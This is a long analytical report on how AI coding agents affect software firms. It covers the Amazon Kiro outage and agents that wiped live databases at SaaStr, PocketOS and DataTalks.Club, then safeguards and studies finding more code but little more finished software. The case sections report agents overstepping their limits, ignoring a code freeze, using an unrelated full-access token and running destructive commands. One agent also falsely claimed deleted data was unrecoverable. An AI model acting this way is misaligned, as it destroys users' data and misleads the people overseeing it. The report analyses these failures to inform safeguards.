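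Amazon investigates its failures through a process called Correction of Error, and AWS wrote an internal report on the December disruption, which TechRadar says the company never made public. The report should show what the engineer asked Kiro to do, whether anyone approved the deletion and why the rebuild took so long. Amazon has not released its reviews of the March incidents either. The press has quoted phrases from the briefing note but has not published its two versions in full, so readers cannot see what other factors the note listed or how much weight it gave to AI.

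The list of incidents behind the "trend" is also missing from the public record. It would show how many incidents there were from the third quarter of 2025 onwards, how many involved AI-assisted changes, and how both numbers compare with earlier quarters. Meta's leaked figures include a percentage rise in incidents, but Amazon has no comparable public figure, nor a public measure of how much more software its developers delivered.

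Even with a full list of incidents, readers would need to know the share of all Amazon's code changes that engineers make with AI to tell a coincidence from a pattern of harm. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If the company came close to that target, AI tools would be involved in many incidents by chance, as Amazon implied when it called Kiro's involvement a "coincidence". By the same reasoning, one AI-related incident out of four in March could be a low proportion.

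Amazon can collect that number only if it records which tools engineers used for each change. In October 2026, its engineering leaders revised the guideline that describes a software engineer's role to stress that outcomes matter more than the choice of tools, according to *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). That may be a sound way to judge engineers, but investigators still need the record of tools to determine whether AI contributed to an outage.

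## How an agent's unchecked action becomes an outage or a breach

Amazon has not released its internal report on the Cost Explorer disruption, so outsiders cannot trace how the engineer's request led to the deletion. Three failures elsewhere are better documented because the customers who lost data wrote detailed accounts. In each case, a coding agent deleted a live database that it had no need to touch.

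### SaaStr: a deletion during a code freeze

Replit is an online platform where people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days using it to build an app for SaaStr's members. He had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing. When some of its database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

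According to SaaStr, Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. But the freeze existed only as instructions in a conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce it. Replit also gave each app a single database for both testing and real use, not the two Lemkin had assumed, so the agent could reach the live data.

The agent then told him that the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and restored it, reportedly within a couple of hours (The Stack). Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025). He announced separate test and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

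Many reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". A model produces such explanations when asked, and they may not match what led to the action. This agent had also just been wrong about whether the data could be restored, so its explanation deserves little weight.

### PocketOS: a test task that reached live data

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent met a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

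The agent had used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. He says Railway's tokens could not be limited. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens limited to a workspace, project or environment existed, though the sign-up process did not make clear which one to pick. Even with those limits, a token for managing the live site's addresses might have been able to delete the site's data.

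Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used an older programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately without requiring confirmation. The backups were no longer visible either, and Crane had to restore a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

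Railway recovered the data on Sunday from off-site disaster backups. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The repair was apparently quick, and most of the delay came from establishing that it could be done.

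Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a fully permissioned token, and an old interface that lacked the usual 48-hour delay. Railway has since added the delay. Crane also blames Cursor, which advertises guardrails against destructive commands. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its article includes no reply from either.

### DataTalks.Club: a clean-up with the wrong list

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes what went wrong on the evening of 26 February 2026, when he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS.

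Grigorev managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers, networks and databases from written descriptions. Terraform keeps a "state file", a list of everything it has built. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, he put the new website in the same Terraform setup as the live course platform, although Claude advised him to keep them apart. The failure then developed in five steps:

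1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to build them again.
2. He noticed the long list of new items, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent put the old file in place of the current one, which he didn't notice.
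4. The agent announced that it would run "terraform destroy", which removes everything on the list. Grigorev let it go ahead, since it seemed logical to remove the duplicates with the tool that had made them.
5. The list now described the live platform. The command deleted its servers, its network, a database with two and a half years of coursework, and the automatic backups.

AWS's support staff found a database copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had upgraded his support contract to get faster help, which added about 10% to his AWS bill.

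Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake alone would have left Grigorev with some unwanted duplicates. He lost the database because the agent also swapped the files and he accepted the "destroy" command without checking what it covered. He blames himself, mainly for delegating commands he should have reviewed.

### From permission to damage

These failures followed a similar pattern. An agent had more permissions than its task required, usually because it had inherited them from the person running it. It acted on a wrong assumption about the system, and nobody who understood the system better checked the action first. The action was fast and far-reaching, and the damage was hard to undo.

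The Sev 1 data exposure at Meta in March 2026 shows that an agent can cause a breach without access to the sensitive system. Meta's agent only had to post advice on an internal forum, because the employee who followed it had the permissions needed to expose the data. Meta's incident report, which The Information saw, named other causes that have not been made public, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. A source said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the exposure.

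| Case | Permission | Wrong assumption | Missing check | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Could change live data while building the app | Unknown | Separate databases, or a freeze that the platform enforced | Reportedly a couple of hours |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Could delete all the cloud systems | The list held only duplicates | A person reading the list before the deletion | 24 hours |
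| Meta, March 2026 | Could post advice without approval | The advice was safe to follow | An expert reading the advice | About two hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Had a token for the whole account | The deletion would affect only the test system | A confirmation or a delay | About two days |

The assumption in the PocketOS row comes from the agent's own explanation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to treat that explanation with some skepticism. The assumption is plausible because the agent was working on the test system, but nobody has confirmed it.

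In two of the four cases, a person had a chance to stop the damage. Grigorev saw the agent announce the command, and Meta's employee chose to follow the advice. Neither spotted the mistake, because each relied on the agent's understanding of the system. A second approval is useful only if the approver checks that understanding against another source. Terraform can list what it is about to delete, and that list would have included Grigorev's database.

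SaaStr and PocketOS had also given their agents written rules forbidding the actions the agents later took. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement has to come from the systems that agents connect to. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events, similarly treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which a model's behaviour does harm in combination with credentials, tools and delegated authority.

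### Speed, parallel agents and slow diagnosis

In another case, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The agent had mishandled Windows junctions, which are links that make a folder in one place appear in another, according to the headline of SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. At about 466 files a second, a developer who noticed the mistake after ten seconds would have lost more than 4,600 files.

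Agents run more commands for each minute of human attention than a person's script does, although the script could delete files just as fast. If a developer supervises five agents and each runs a command every 30 seconds, she has 600 commands an hour to check, or six seconds for each if she does nothing else. If the agents share the same credentials and instructions, they may also make the same mistake in several places before she sees the first. The potential damage therefore depends on how many agents hold a permission as well as on how broad it is.

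The number of changes that agents start can grow quickly. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that agents triggered more than half of about six million daily deployments at Vercel, a web hosting company, in June 2026, up from under 3% six months earlier. Many of these deployments were previews that no customer sees, so the figure mainly measures the share of changes that agents start and is little evidence of risk to live systems.

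Finding the cause of a failure doesn't speed up in the same way. An engineer who breaks something herself can start from what she remembers trying to do, but if an agent broke it, she first has to reconstruct what it changed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises research that found that, even before agents, reviewers struggled most with understanding other people's changes. Developers report the same trouble with unfamiliar code from agents, and sometimes accept passing tests as proof that it is correct.

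Grigorev learned that something was wrong only when he found his course platform down, and he then had to ask the agent where the database was. Lemkin might have given up on his data if he had believed the agent. But agents usually leave a record of their commands, which a tired engineer working by hand may not do. A day later, Crane could quote the exact command that deleted his data. Someone who knows the system is still needed to work out why the recorded commands caused the damage.

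### Safeguards and what they cost

Most of the ordinary safeguards are older than coding agents. They slow work down by different amounts, and the evidence for them is uneven.

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Someone has to work out what those are, and if they allow too little, the agent stops. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, and in 42% of them the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. The paper also shows that limits are hard to set, because agents often have good reasons to use files outside the project, such as a program's settings or shared software packages. Limits also don't stop an agent from using the permissions it has to do more than it was asked, a problem that *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes. Even so, a token that worked only in the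 test environment would have saved PocketOS's data.

*Separate test and live systems* keep experiments away from customers' data. Replit's agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, according to Replit, so the 2025 deletion should no longer be possible by the same route. In a thread on Replit's forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepts the reasons for the separation but finds it "a little annoying" during rapid development. Other users replied with ways to join the two databases again. Separation fails if the test system contains credentials for the live system, as it did at PocketOS.

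With *staged release*, or gradual rollout, a change takes longer to reach all users. According to paddo, Vercel releases a change to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage, so it takes a day to reach everyone. Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week.

*Automatic rollback* usually works alongside staged release, and Stripe, a payments company, provides the best figures for it. In one year Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases, or 18%, because they failed their checks. The service was available more than 99.999% of the time, so frequent releases and high reliability can go together. Stripe has not said how many of the 1,100 were false alarms, so it is unclear how many would have caused an outage. Even with staged rollout and a saved working configuration, Microsoft's Azure cloud service had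 an outage of eight and a half hours in October 2025, because no test covered two versions of its control system running together.

Neither method would have protected the three databases, because deleting a database is not a release and returning to older code does not restore data. Replit's rollback leaves databases unchanged by default, and restoring a live database is a separate procedure. Data can be protected instead by delaying deletion, as Railway does for 48 hours, or by keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach. These measures use some storage and take almost no working time. An automated job now restores and tests a fresh copy of Grigorev's database every night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. However, a backup cannot undo a sent email or a payment, and some owners have no usable copy. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television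 season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

*Human approval* is the most flexible safeguard, because a person can catch a mistake that nobody wrote a rule for, but it also takes the most attention. Participants in the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and no longer reading requests when tired or short of time. Claude Code's Auto Mode exists partly to reduce this fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that requests show whether an action can be undone, so that people can save their attention for actions that can't.

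*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often. The experienced users may have learned to watch the work as a whole instead of checking each step. This suits editing code, where a mistake can wait a few minutes, but it would not have helped Crane, who had nine seconds to intervene.

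Grigorev has gone furthest and now runs every Terraform command himself. This is little extra work for one person who changes his servers now and then. A company with hundreds of agents would lose much of the speed it bought them for by doing the same, so it has more reason to rely on narrow credentials and delayed deletion, which work even when nobody is paying attention.

### How often agents fail, and whether people do better

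A single well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. Engineers can use such a report to close the same gap in their own systems, as Railway and Replit did. But case reports cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody counts the tasks that went well.

Larger collections have the same weakness, because people rarely write about minor mistakes such as a lost file that they restored in a minute. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classifies 547 reported incidents and rates 326 (60%) as high or critical in severity. Data loss occurred in 31% and a security breach in 18.5%. The typical agent mistake is probably much milder than these reported incidents. Some collections also mix real harm with demonstrations by researchers. *The Agent Incident Registry* separates the two. It counts the deletion on Replit as real harm, but lists an attack that could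 have extracted data from Microsoft's Copilot as a demonstration, since no customer is known to have been harmed.

Benchmarks can measure how often agents overstep, because researchers set every task and inspect every result. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) suggests that coding agents often do more than their tasks require. On coding tasks, they made unintended edits to existing code in up to 59% of cases. On system tasks, they altered the environment, for example by installing software, in up to 53% of runs, and left behind test or draft files that nobody had requested in up to 79%. A stray test file is a nuisance rather than an incident, and the results don't show how often overstepping seriously damages a live system.

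Like Amazon's statements about Kiro, they also lack a comparison with people. People delete the wrong things too, and so does ordinary automation. On 19 October 2025, one copy of an AWS program that maintains internet addresses applied an old plan, and another copy then ran a clean-up that deleted a record still in use. paddo reports that an important database service was down for nearly three hours and that the effects on other services lasted about fourteen. An out-of-date plan and a clean-up caused this outage without a coding agent, four months before Grigorev's and on a far larger scale.

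## Why more code has not become as much more software: a study of 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, compares companies that use coding agents with similar companies that don't, which neither Meta's figures nor the case reports do. It covers 718 firms and uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps managers track what their engineering teams do.

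The August 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million work events from roughly 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. Jellyfish combines records of code with records from calendars, staff databases and Jira, a program teams use to list tasks and mark them as resolved. It also records the use of the AI tools GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Chen and Stratton could therefore track both the code each firm wrote and the work it finished, whereas Meta's figures of 220% for code changes and 36% for features may describe different software.

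### Comparing firms that adopted at different times

Chen and Stratton use difference-in-differences. For example, if firms with agents go from 100 finished tasks a month to 130, while firms without agents go from 100 to 110 over the same months, the estimated effect of agents is 30 minus 10, or 20 tasks a month. Subtracting the change at firms without agents removes the effect of whatever affected both groups, such as a busy season. Comparing each firm with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as better engineers.

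The answer is right only if the adopters would also have gained 10 without agents, an assumption that economists call parallel trends. If the adopters were fast-growing firms that would have reached 125 anyway, agents added only 5. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption, but they can't observe how the adopters would have done afterwards without agents.

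The design is "staggered" because firms adopt in different months. A firm that adopts in July can serve as a comparison for a January adopter until then. The reverse comparison is riskier. If the January adopter's output is still rising in July because its engineers are getting better with the tool, the method subtracts that rise from the July adopter's gain as if it were ordinary growth. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to developers inside one company, and its estimates of the rise in pull requests ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the technique.

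Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption is close to accidental. Before a firm buys an AI tool, it usually gathers information, gets security and legal approval and runs a small pilot. These steps take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

### Code and finished work

| Measure | Effect of coding assistants | Effect of coding agents |
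|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Issues resolved | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |
| Epics completed | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

In Jira, an issue is a single task and an epic is a whole project or feature. Chen and Stratton count issues as output because teams resolve them once the code is running on the live system. Issues therefore measure delivered output better than pull requests do, though they still include work that users never notice.

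"Not significant" means that chance could easily have produced a difference of that size, not that the effect was zero. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%, but not one of 5% or 10%. For a firm with 100 engineers, 10% more finished work would be like hiring ten more. The headline of Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

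The evidence that code grew faster than output is stronger than the evidence that output did not grow at all. If code rose 30% and finished issues rose at most 12%, code per finished issue rose at least 16% (1.30 ÷ 1.12 = 1.16). The extra code must have gone into longer solutions to the same tasks, rewriting, work that nobody recorded as an issue, or changes that were still waiting.

Chen and Stratton also found no significant effect on employment. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, as counted on LinkedIn. Their estimate for engineers alone is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

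### Code review as the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the paper, the number of changes reviewers requested per pull request nearly doubled, while pull requests stayed about the same size. The steady size is consistent with the main results, since 30% more lines spread over 23% more pull requests makes each one only about 6% longer.

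Chen and Stratton also interviewed engineers. One junior engineer told them that people could write code quickly but "code review was still the bottleneck". Only one senior colleague could approve changes on the project, and had time to look at the junior engineer's work about once a week.

Even if reviews went perfectly, software output would rise less than coding speed. Suppose that a feature takes 100 hours, of which coding takes 30, and planning, review, testing and release take the other 70. If an agent makes coding three times faster, coding takes 10 hours and the whole feature takes 80. The team can then finish 25% more features in the same time (100 ÷ 80 = 1.25). Even if coding took no time, the team could finish only 43% more. The 30% share is realistic, since the consultancy Bain puts writing and testing code at about 25–35% of the work, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding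 Tools*.

Computer scientists call this reasoning Amdahl's law. It explains why output rises less than coding speed, but it can't fully explain what Chen and Stratton found. In the example, the team uses the time it saves to plan, review and release more features, so code and features both grow by 25%. At the firms in the study, code grew much more than finished work, which suggests that developers spent much of the saved time writing more code.

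That extra code has to be reviewed, and a review queue grows much faster than the number of changes entering it. In the simplest model, changes arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in turn. The average wait before a review begins is the length of a review multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load), where load is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use. If a review takes an hour and the reviewer is busy 70% of the time, a change waits 2 hours and 20 minutes on average. At 90% it waits 9 hours, nearly four times as long, though the reviewer receives only 29% more changes.

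The 23% rise in pull requests would take this reviewer from 70% to 86% of capacity and the wait to a little over 6 hours. A longer wait does not by itself reduce output, however. As long as the reviewer can keep up, the changes come out at the same rate as they go in, only later. Output suffers when reviews also become slower, as they did in the study:

- If each review takes 10% longer as well, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and the average wait is about 20 hours.
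- If each takes 20% longer, more work arrives than the reviewer can do, and the backlog grows every week.
- If each takes 43% longer, the reviewer can work at full capacity and still approve only as many changes as before the agents came.

So moderate increases in the number of changes and in the trouble each one causes can together cancel the whole gain. This is also the main idea of Chen and Stratton's model, in which AI affects both how much code developers produce and how good the drafts are. If the drafts are worse, each one takes more work to review, and less of the gain in coding reaches the finished product. Reviewers are usually developers too, so reviewing other people's drafts leaves them less time for their own work.

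*Queue & AI* (2026) adds two complications to the simple queue. With AI, the average piece of work takes less time, but a few pieces take far longer than before, and everything behind them has to wait. Reviewers also miss some errors, which return to the queue later as bugs to fix. A firm's results could therefore improve at first, with the gain shrinking as the rework arrives.

If firms ask for more changes because drafts are poor, better drafts would help in a way that extra reviewers would not. But firms may have other reasons. Pipeline Mag points out that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages, as Amazon did for its most important shopping systems in March 2026. If firms did this around the time they adopted agents, reviews would have slowed even if the drafts were as good as before. Reviewers may also have been more suspicious of code from agents than of the same code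 from a colleague.

Automated reviewers could also inflate the numbers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bots wrote about half of all comments on pull requests, and the researchers counted only the human ones. Pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the same developers' other pull requests, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so reviewers, at that company at least, seem to have needed longer to understand the code.

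Chen and Stratton's main results do not include bugs or incidents. A preliminary version of the study covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, and Jellyfish wrote that code quality in that sample did not seem to be suffering. That is hard to reconcile with the later finding that reviewers asked for more revisions, unless the reviewers were catching the extra faults before release. If they were, slower review would partly explain why live systems stayed reliable, and a firm that hurried its reviewers would get more incidents along with more software.

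### Weak points in the study

The estimates cover whole firms, including engineers who never used the tool. If half of a firm's engineers use agents and write 60% more code, the firm's total rises by 30%. Chen and Stratton say this is probably why their figures for code are lower than most others. But the same dilution affects the figures for output, so it can't explain why code rose so much more. It also means that the upper limit on the rise in output is higher for users than for the firm. If half the engineers used agents, a limit of 12% for the firm would be a limit of 24% for the users.

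The adoption dates are also approximate. *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, a post by Chen and Stratton on Jellyfish's website, dates a firm's adoption from the day it began to use a business licence. If engineers had been using the same tool on private accounts, they would already have been faster before that day, and the estimated effect would be too small.

Counting issues raises a different problem, because a team with agents might take on bigger tasks and resolve the same number of them. To test this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change after adoption. This is a good check on the size of the tasks but a poor one on how well the engineers did them. If a developer used an agent to add thorough tests to a routine fix, the predicted time for that issue would be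 the same as before.

Jellyfish suggests several such uses for the saved time, including more testing and repairing old, badly structured code. It also sells a product for measuring engineering work, and its customers pay to find problems like a gap between activity and results. But it had a limited role in the study, supplying the data and checking the manuscript only for confidential information.

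If assistants had freed engineers for more valuable work, that work should have become a larger share of their tasks. Chen and Stratton checked this using the descriptions of 17 million Jira issues. Before adoption, AI could have helped with 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks, mainly coding that needed little knowledge of the company. After adoption, that share rose by one percentage point, with engineers getting slightly more routine coding and slightly less planning and coordination. The post covers only assistants, so agents may have had a different effect.

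The timing of adoption may be less accidental than Chen and Stratton hope. A firm with energetic managers might get through its legal checks quickly and also be better at finishing projects, which would make agents look more useful than they are. A firm in trouble might buy agents because it was about to lose engineers, which would make them look less useful. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) addresses this problem with a natural experiment at 5,414 multinational firms, comparing them by the date of a review that affected when they adopted GitHub Copilot rather than by the adoption date they chose. A year after the review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. However, that study covers hiring and employment, so it can't be used to check Chen and Stratton's findings on finished software.

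Finally, the data in the August version stop in March 2026. Many firms had used agents for only a few months by then, and both the agents and the firms' habits were changing. Studies disagree on which change matters more. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that the gain among early users of Claude Code jumped when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. If that is typical, a study that ends four months later captures little of what the newer models can do. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after three model releases, including that one, but few developers without AI remained for comparison. In their data, pull requests rose about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the gain was larger among developers who had used it more.

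Chen and Stratton have since extended their data by five months, to August 2026. The version of 14 November covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). Woodruff had argued days earlier that developers now produce code faster than they can read it, and writes that the new version supports this. The review bottleneck therefore seems to have persisted through the added months.

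### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed the same path outside firms, studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They used public records of the developers' work and Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. Comparing adopters with developers from the same year would have been less reliable, because many people use AI without leaving a trace in public code.

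GitHub's records include releases, the numbered versions of a program that its developers publish for others to use. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Autocomplete" is the early form of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The agents in the last column work while the developer watches.

| Stage of the work | Autocomplete | Autocomplete, according to the model below | Agents |
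|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

The gain gets smaller at almost every stage. Together, autocomplete, supervised agents and agents that also work unattended increase commits by about 180%, projects by about 50% and releases by about 30%. The unattended agents add commits and pull requests, but the gain in releases comes from autocomplete and supervised agents, since unattended agents can't publish a release themselves.

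To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what the previous stage produced and the human effort of checking and assembling it. How far a gain carries over depends mainly on how easily one can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is useless without extra review. Above one, plenty of code can largely make up for a lack of review. The value that best fits the autocomplete data is 0.25, which means code is a poor substitute for human effort.

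With that value, if the output of one stage grows by a factor A, the output of the next grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75, the second number that Demirer and colleagues fitted to the data, measures how much each stage depends on the one before. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting 3.28 into the formula gives 1.54, or 54% more files. Putting 1.54 back in gives 30% more commits, and so on down the middle column of the table. With the two fitted numbers, the formula reproduces the five measured gains fairly well, although pull requests rose less than it predicts.

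The formula also implies that more code alone can add little to releases. As A grows without limit, A⁻³ approaches zero, and the next stage grows by a factor of at most 1.59. After five stages, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by about 9%, hardly more than autocomplete already achieved. In this model, agents do better than autocomplete because they also help with later stages, for example by preparing the pull request. The model is deliberately crude. It treats every stage as equally difficult and assumes that people don't move their effort to the stage where work is accumulating.

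The increases are far larger than Chen and Stratton's, partly because the two studies average differently. Demirer and colleagues average each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 60. Agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. A company's engineers are probably more like the most active quarter. The GitHub study also included only developers who had used the tool, whereas firms that bought it have some engineers who haven't.

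The two studies' findings on releases are more similar than they first appear. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, but the estimated increases for users of GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. It is unclear whether Claude Code was the better tool or had more capable users. This part of the analysis included only developers who had already published releases, so its figures are based on far fewer people than those for commits.

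A release doesn't show that anybody wanted the software, so Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores and measured how much people used them in their first three months. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps also increased in Google's app store and Chrome's extension store, but not on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. Total use of each month's new apps did not rise in any of the stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

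Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people have no more time for apps than before. Their data also leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves and their business customers, which is where Chen and Stratton's evidence is strongest. Although the two studies have different limitations, both found that finished software increased much less than code did.

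### What one company did about its reviews

Review becomes a bottleneck because of how firms choose to check their code, and they can change that. The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave them a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools.

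By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The researchers attribute an increase of roughly 50% to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

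The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, because it also had more developers. The number of people who reviewed them rose only by half, so each reviewer had to deal with about twice as many. By the arithmetic of queues, a reviewer who had been busy 70% of the time would have needed 140%. The company avoided this by changing what a review was:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
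|---|---|---|
| A review by any person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. Late in the period, the company also began to accept some changes on an AI's approval alone. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down only slightly from 91%, so most of the extra code was still merged.

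This may explain why merged pull requests could double at one company while finished work barely rose at the 718 firms in Chen and Stratton's study. The comparison is imperfect because He and colleagues had no data on finished issues and could not measure how much the added code achieved. The gain was also concentrated in newer parts of the codebase. In code from before 2022, the 12% rise was too small to distinguish from chance, and many of Jellyfish's customers presumably have a lot of old code.

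The records available to He and colleagues showed no harm from the company's thinner reviews. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. But developers undo a change only if somebody notices the fault and traces it to that change, and an outage with several causes may never lead to developers undoing any one change. The researchers did not have the company's incident records.

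## Incident and failure rates in software vendors' data

Unlike He and colleagues, companies that sell measurement tools to software teams can often count incidents, because their products connect to both the code and the systems where engineers log failures. These vendors also benefit from alarming results, since they sell products for finding or fixing the problems they describe. Their data come from thousands of teams and shouldn't be dismissed for this reason, but the arithmetic is worth checking.

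### Incidents at low and high AI use

The most dramatic figures come from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*, which covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years to March 2026. Faros sells software that combines data from a company's coding, testing, planning and incident systems. Since September 2026 it has marketed the software mainly as a way to control spending on AI, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

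Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI tool use with its two quarters of highest use, and calculated how much each measure changed.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Epics completed per developer | +66.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
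| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

Comparing each team's low-use and high-use quarters removes lasting differences between teams, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI from other changes over time. AI use was rising across the industry, so a team's low-use quarters will usually be its early ones. If the team gained many customers between those quarters and its high-use ones, its incidents would probably rise whatever tools its developers used. Chen and Stratton, who had a comparison group, found no significant rise in completed epics, while Faros reports a 66.2% rise. General growth may therefore account for some of Faros's other increases too.

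Faros published only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use. This leaves out measures that didn't change as AI use grew, so the results may look more uniform than they were. Faros also required data from only six companies for each measure, so the incident figures could rest on a small part of the sample.

Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own initiative, so the figures mostly describe developers who use assistants or supervise agents. They can't show what happens when agents work unattended.

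Faros describes an incident as an outage, security event or system failure that reaches real users, but its data come from customers' own incident systems, and each customer decides what to log. Comparing a team with itself corrects for these differences only if the team's threshold for logging an incident stayed the same for two years.

### Four times as many incidents, or 58% more?

Faros's incident figures are inconsistent. If each developer merges 16.2% more pull requests, and each pull request comes with 242.7% more incidents, incidents per developer should be about four times as high (1.162 × 3.427 = 3.98). Yet Faros reports only 57.9% more incidents a month. Its bug figures are nearly consistent, since bugs per pull request should have risen 33% (1.54 ÷ 1.162 = 1.33) and Faros reports 28.7%.

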